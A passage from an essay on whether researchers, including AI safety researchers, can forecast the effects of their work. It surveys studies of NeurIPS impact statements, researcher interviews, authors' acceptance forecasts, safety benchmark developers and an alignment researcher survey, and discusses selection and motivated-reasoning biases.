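These figures count both benefits and harms, so the same row includes papers expected to improve privacy and papers expected to reduce it. Most authors mentioned who would be affected, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. Few mentioned when the effects would occur, and those who did usually only distinguished immediate effects from later ones, which is too vague to check. Some authors wrote only about benefits, and a few stated outright that their work had no negative effects.

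Efficiency was the most common kind of impact, and authors generally presented it as a benefit to society. The x-risk sheet, however, lists efficiency among the general goals that suggest a capabilities externality. None of the kinds of impact in Nanayakkara and colleagues' study is about bringing powerful AI closer.

One team in the sample made a counterfactual argument that is common in the debate over safety research. They wrote that their method improved on existing capabilities without adding a radically new one, so it was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology that was already available. This may well be right for a single paper, but it is open to Shevlane and Dafoe's objection that researchers should ask what they want the whole field to do.

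Authors had little incentive to write thorough statements, so they may have foreseen more than they wrote. In a survey of 50 researchers that both teams cite, most had spent less than two hours on the statement. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but they also said they might reject papers on ethical grounds. This gave authors a reason not to draw attention to serious harms. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

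### Good intentions as a reason not to look

Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities for *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how researchers think about unintended consequences. Half were doctoral students or postdocs, half were professors, and nine worked mainly on AI. All 20 said researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had already seen some result from their own work. None looked for them in advance as a regular part of their research. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

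Several participants thought they had less need to look for harms because they were trying to help. One professor reasoned that the research was designed to reduce an existing problem, so "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". Safety researchers could easily reason the same way, since their field exists to reduce harm. But having a good purpose, as the researchers who made language models follow instructions did, is little evidence about side effects.

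Some other participants believed that university ethics boards would catch most problems. But these boards protect the people who take part in a study, and American rules stop them from considering wider effects on society. Many participants thought their work was at too early a stage to cause much harm, but none could say at what stage they would need to start looking for harm.

When researchers did learn about a problem with their work, they often heard about it from someone else. One researcher changed topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the work. A student dropped an idea because a supervisor saw how people could misuse it. This suggests that asking an outsider may be more useful than filling in a form alone, although the study didn't test that.

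Do and colleagues interviewed twenty people whose research had led, or could lead, to systems that the public uses. A sample that small can show how such people reason but not how common each attitude is. Safety researchers often argue about side effects, so they probably think about them more often than the participants did.

### Authors' forecasts about their own papers

Most of the evidence so far is about whether researchers think of possible effects. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) tested whether researchers' predictions came true. Shortly after the NeurIPS 2021 deadline, they asked authors to estimate the chance that the conference would accept each of their papers, and reminded them that the conference had accepted about 21 percent of papers over the previous four years.

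Authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS gave them a median 70 percent chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted 25.8 percent of submissions. More than one in 20 predictions put the chance at 100 percent. Low predictions were quite accurate, but above 35 percent, papers with higher predictions were no more likely to be accepted.

The team also calculated Brier scores, which here are the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. Authors would have scored about 0.19 if they had ignored what they knew about their own papers and repeated the 21 percent given in the question. Even experienced authors did much worse. Those whom the conference had invited to review other papers scored 0.36, and those invited to supervise reviewers scored 0.33.

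Acceptance is partly luck, which makes it harder for authors to predict. When the organisers gave some of the papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed about 23 percent of those papers. But luck can't explain why authors were so optimistic on average, because it helps some papers and hurts others.

Authors also compared their own papers by scientific contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had preferred the rejected one 34 percent of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two joint papers disagreed almost as often, at 32 percent, even though they knew the work better than any reviewer could. It would be surprising if they agreed more closely about something as remote as the effect on AI risk.

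Rastogi and colleagues received 9,907 predictions, about 27 percent of those possible. Papers that NeurIPS later accepted made up 27 percent of the responses, close to their share of all submissions, so successful authors were not much more likely to reply. Some authors may have exaggerated their predictions in case a reviewer saw them, although the team promised privacy.

The result is a reason to distrust researchers' confidence in their own work, but it applies only loosely to AI safety. An author who overestimates the chance of acceptance may be overestimating the paper's quality or the reviewers' judgment. Neither mistake is strong evidence that the same author would underestimate how much a method speeds up AI. Someone who overrates a paper's importance might even exaggerate its side effects along with its benefits.

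### Benchmark developers who don't know who uses their work

NeurIPS authors find out whether they were right, but the outcome of a safety benchmark is harder to see. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). The developers hoped that people would use their benchmarks to compare models, guide progress and hold companies to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone did.

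One developer had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, and presented it at a conference, but still wasn't sure whether other companies or research groups had adopted it. Even developers who had tried out their benchmarks with real clients lacked information about wider use.

The participants who worked in industry made their own safety decisions using records of how people used their products, user feedback, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They didn't rely on published benchmarks. One participant thought that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign, and another worried that benchmarks could give developers "a false sense" of safety.

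A safety benchmark's effect on risk depends on whether and how people use it. If nobody uses it, the work was wasted but probably did no harm. If a company uses it to find and fix faults, it may have done a lot of good. If a company trains its model to get a high score and then advertises the result, the benchmark may have made an unsafe product easier to sell. A developer who doesn't know which of these happened can't learn from one benchmark how to forecast the effects of the next.

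Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, and Li and colleagues present their work as an early snapshot. Developers of the best-known benchmarks can see from company announcements that people use them.

### Whether alignment researchers accept the side effects

In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of them recruited through a post on LessWrong (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Respondents generally disagreed with the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." They also tended to reject the claim that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals".

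Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents think capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment research is unlikely to speed it up much. Their answers can't show this, because respondents could have disagreed with the statement for other reasons. "Some probability" could mean one in a thousand, and almost any useful research carries that much risk. Respondents could also have expected a substantial speed-up but thought the safety benefit was larger. Roughly two-thirds of them supported pausing or slowing AI development, so most of them cared about its pace.

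Survey respondents wrongly predicted that other alignment researchers would see the two kinds of work as incompatible. They were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising, so the mistake didn't come from a general ignorance of their colleagues' views. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that researchers guess how their peers would vote before publishing. Alignment researchers who followed this suggestion would have guessed badly on this question, and might have withheld work that most of their colleagues would have wanted them to publish.

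Only about 40 percent of respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and people who read LessWrong may not be typical of safety researchers at companies or universities. AE Studio also does alignment research, and its staff described the result as particularly interesting for their agenda. The most important limitation is that people who think alignment research does more harm than good are unlikely to enter the field or stay in it, so a survey of those who stay will tend to show approval.

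### Where bias could come from

These studies measured what authors thought to mention, how confident they were about reviewers, and what they considered acceptable. None of them scored predictions about the net effect of research on AI risk. There are still good reasons to expect such predictions to be biased, and one of them applies even to perfectly honest people.

Suppose 100 researchers each consider a different project, and every project has a true net effect of zero. Their estimates are unbiased but imprecise, and fall on a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten days of work by the safety field. About half of the researchers will estimate a positive effect and go ahead, believing on average that their projects add eight days. So even if nobody has reasoned badly, the people who do the research will be too optimistic as a group.

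Motivated reasoning, in which people judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion, could make this worse. Researchers' careers, friendships and salaries depend on their work being worthwhile, and plausible estimates in the break-even model can support either conclusion. In the earlier example, a project that brings dangerous AI forward by a full day is net positive if at least 0.32 of that day comes back later, and 0.32 is well inside Christiano's range. A researcher who wants to continue only has to find the arguments for 0.4 a little more convincing than those for 0.2, and will probably feel they read the evidence fairly.

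Researchers can also overestimate the danger of publishing their work, because it is flattering to believe that an idea is too powerful to publish safely. MIRI may have done this when it kept secret research that then largely failed, and so may the newcomers to interpretability whom Nanda thought far too worried. Exaggerating the importance of a result may therefore make a researcher too willing either to publish it or to keep it secret.

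Better feedback would help, but probably not enough. NeurIPS authors were far too confident, even though they learned the outcome of their submissions within four months and many had submitted papers before. A safety researcher may wait years for any sign of a paper's effects, and even then can't observe what would have happened without the paper.

Researchers could at least forecast the steps between their work and its effect on risk. In 2023, Zou and colleagues could have estimated the chance that somebody would use their method to remove a model's refusals within two years, or that a leading company would adopt it for monitoring. A benchmark developer could predict how many companies will report scores. Others could check these forecasts and, over time, learn whose to trust. Someone with an excellent record might still misjudge whether their work lowers or raises risk, because that also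 depends on how much the lost time was worth.
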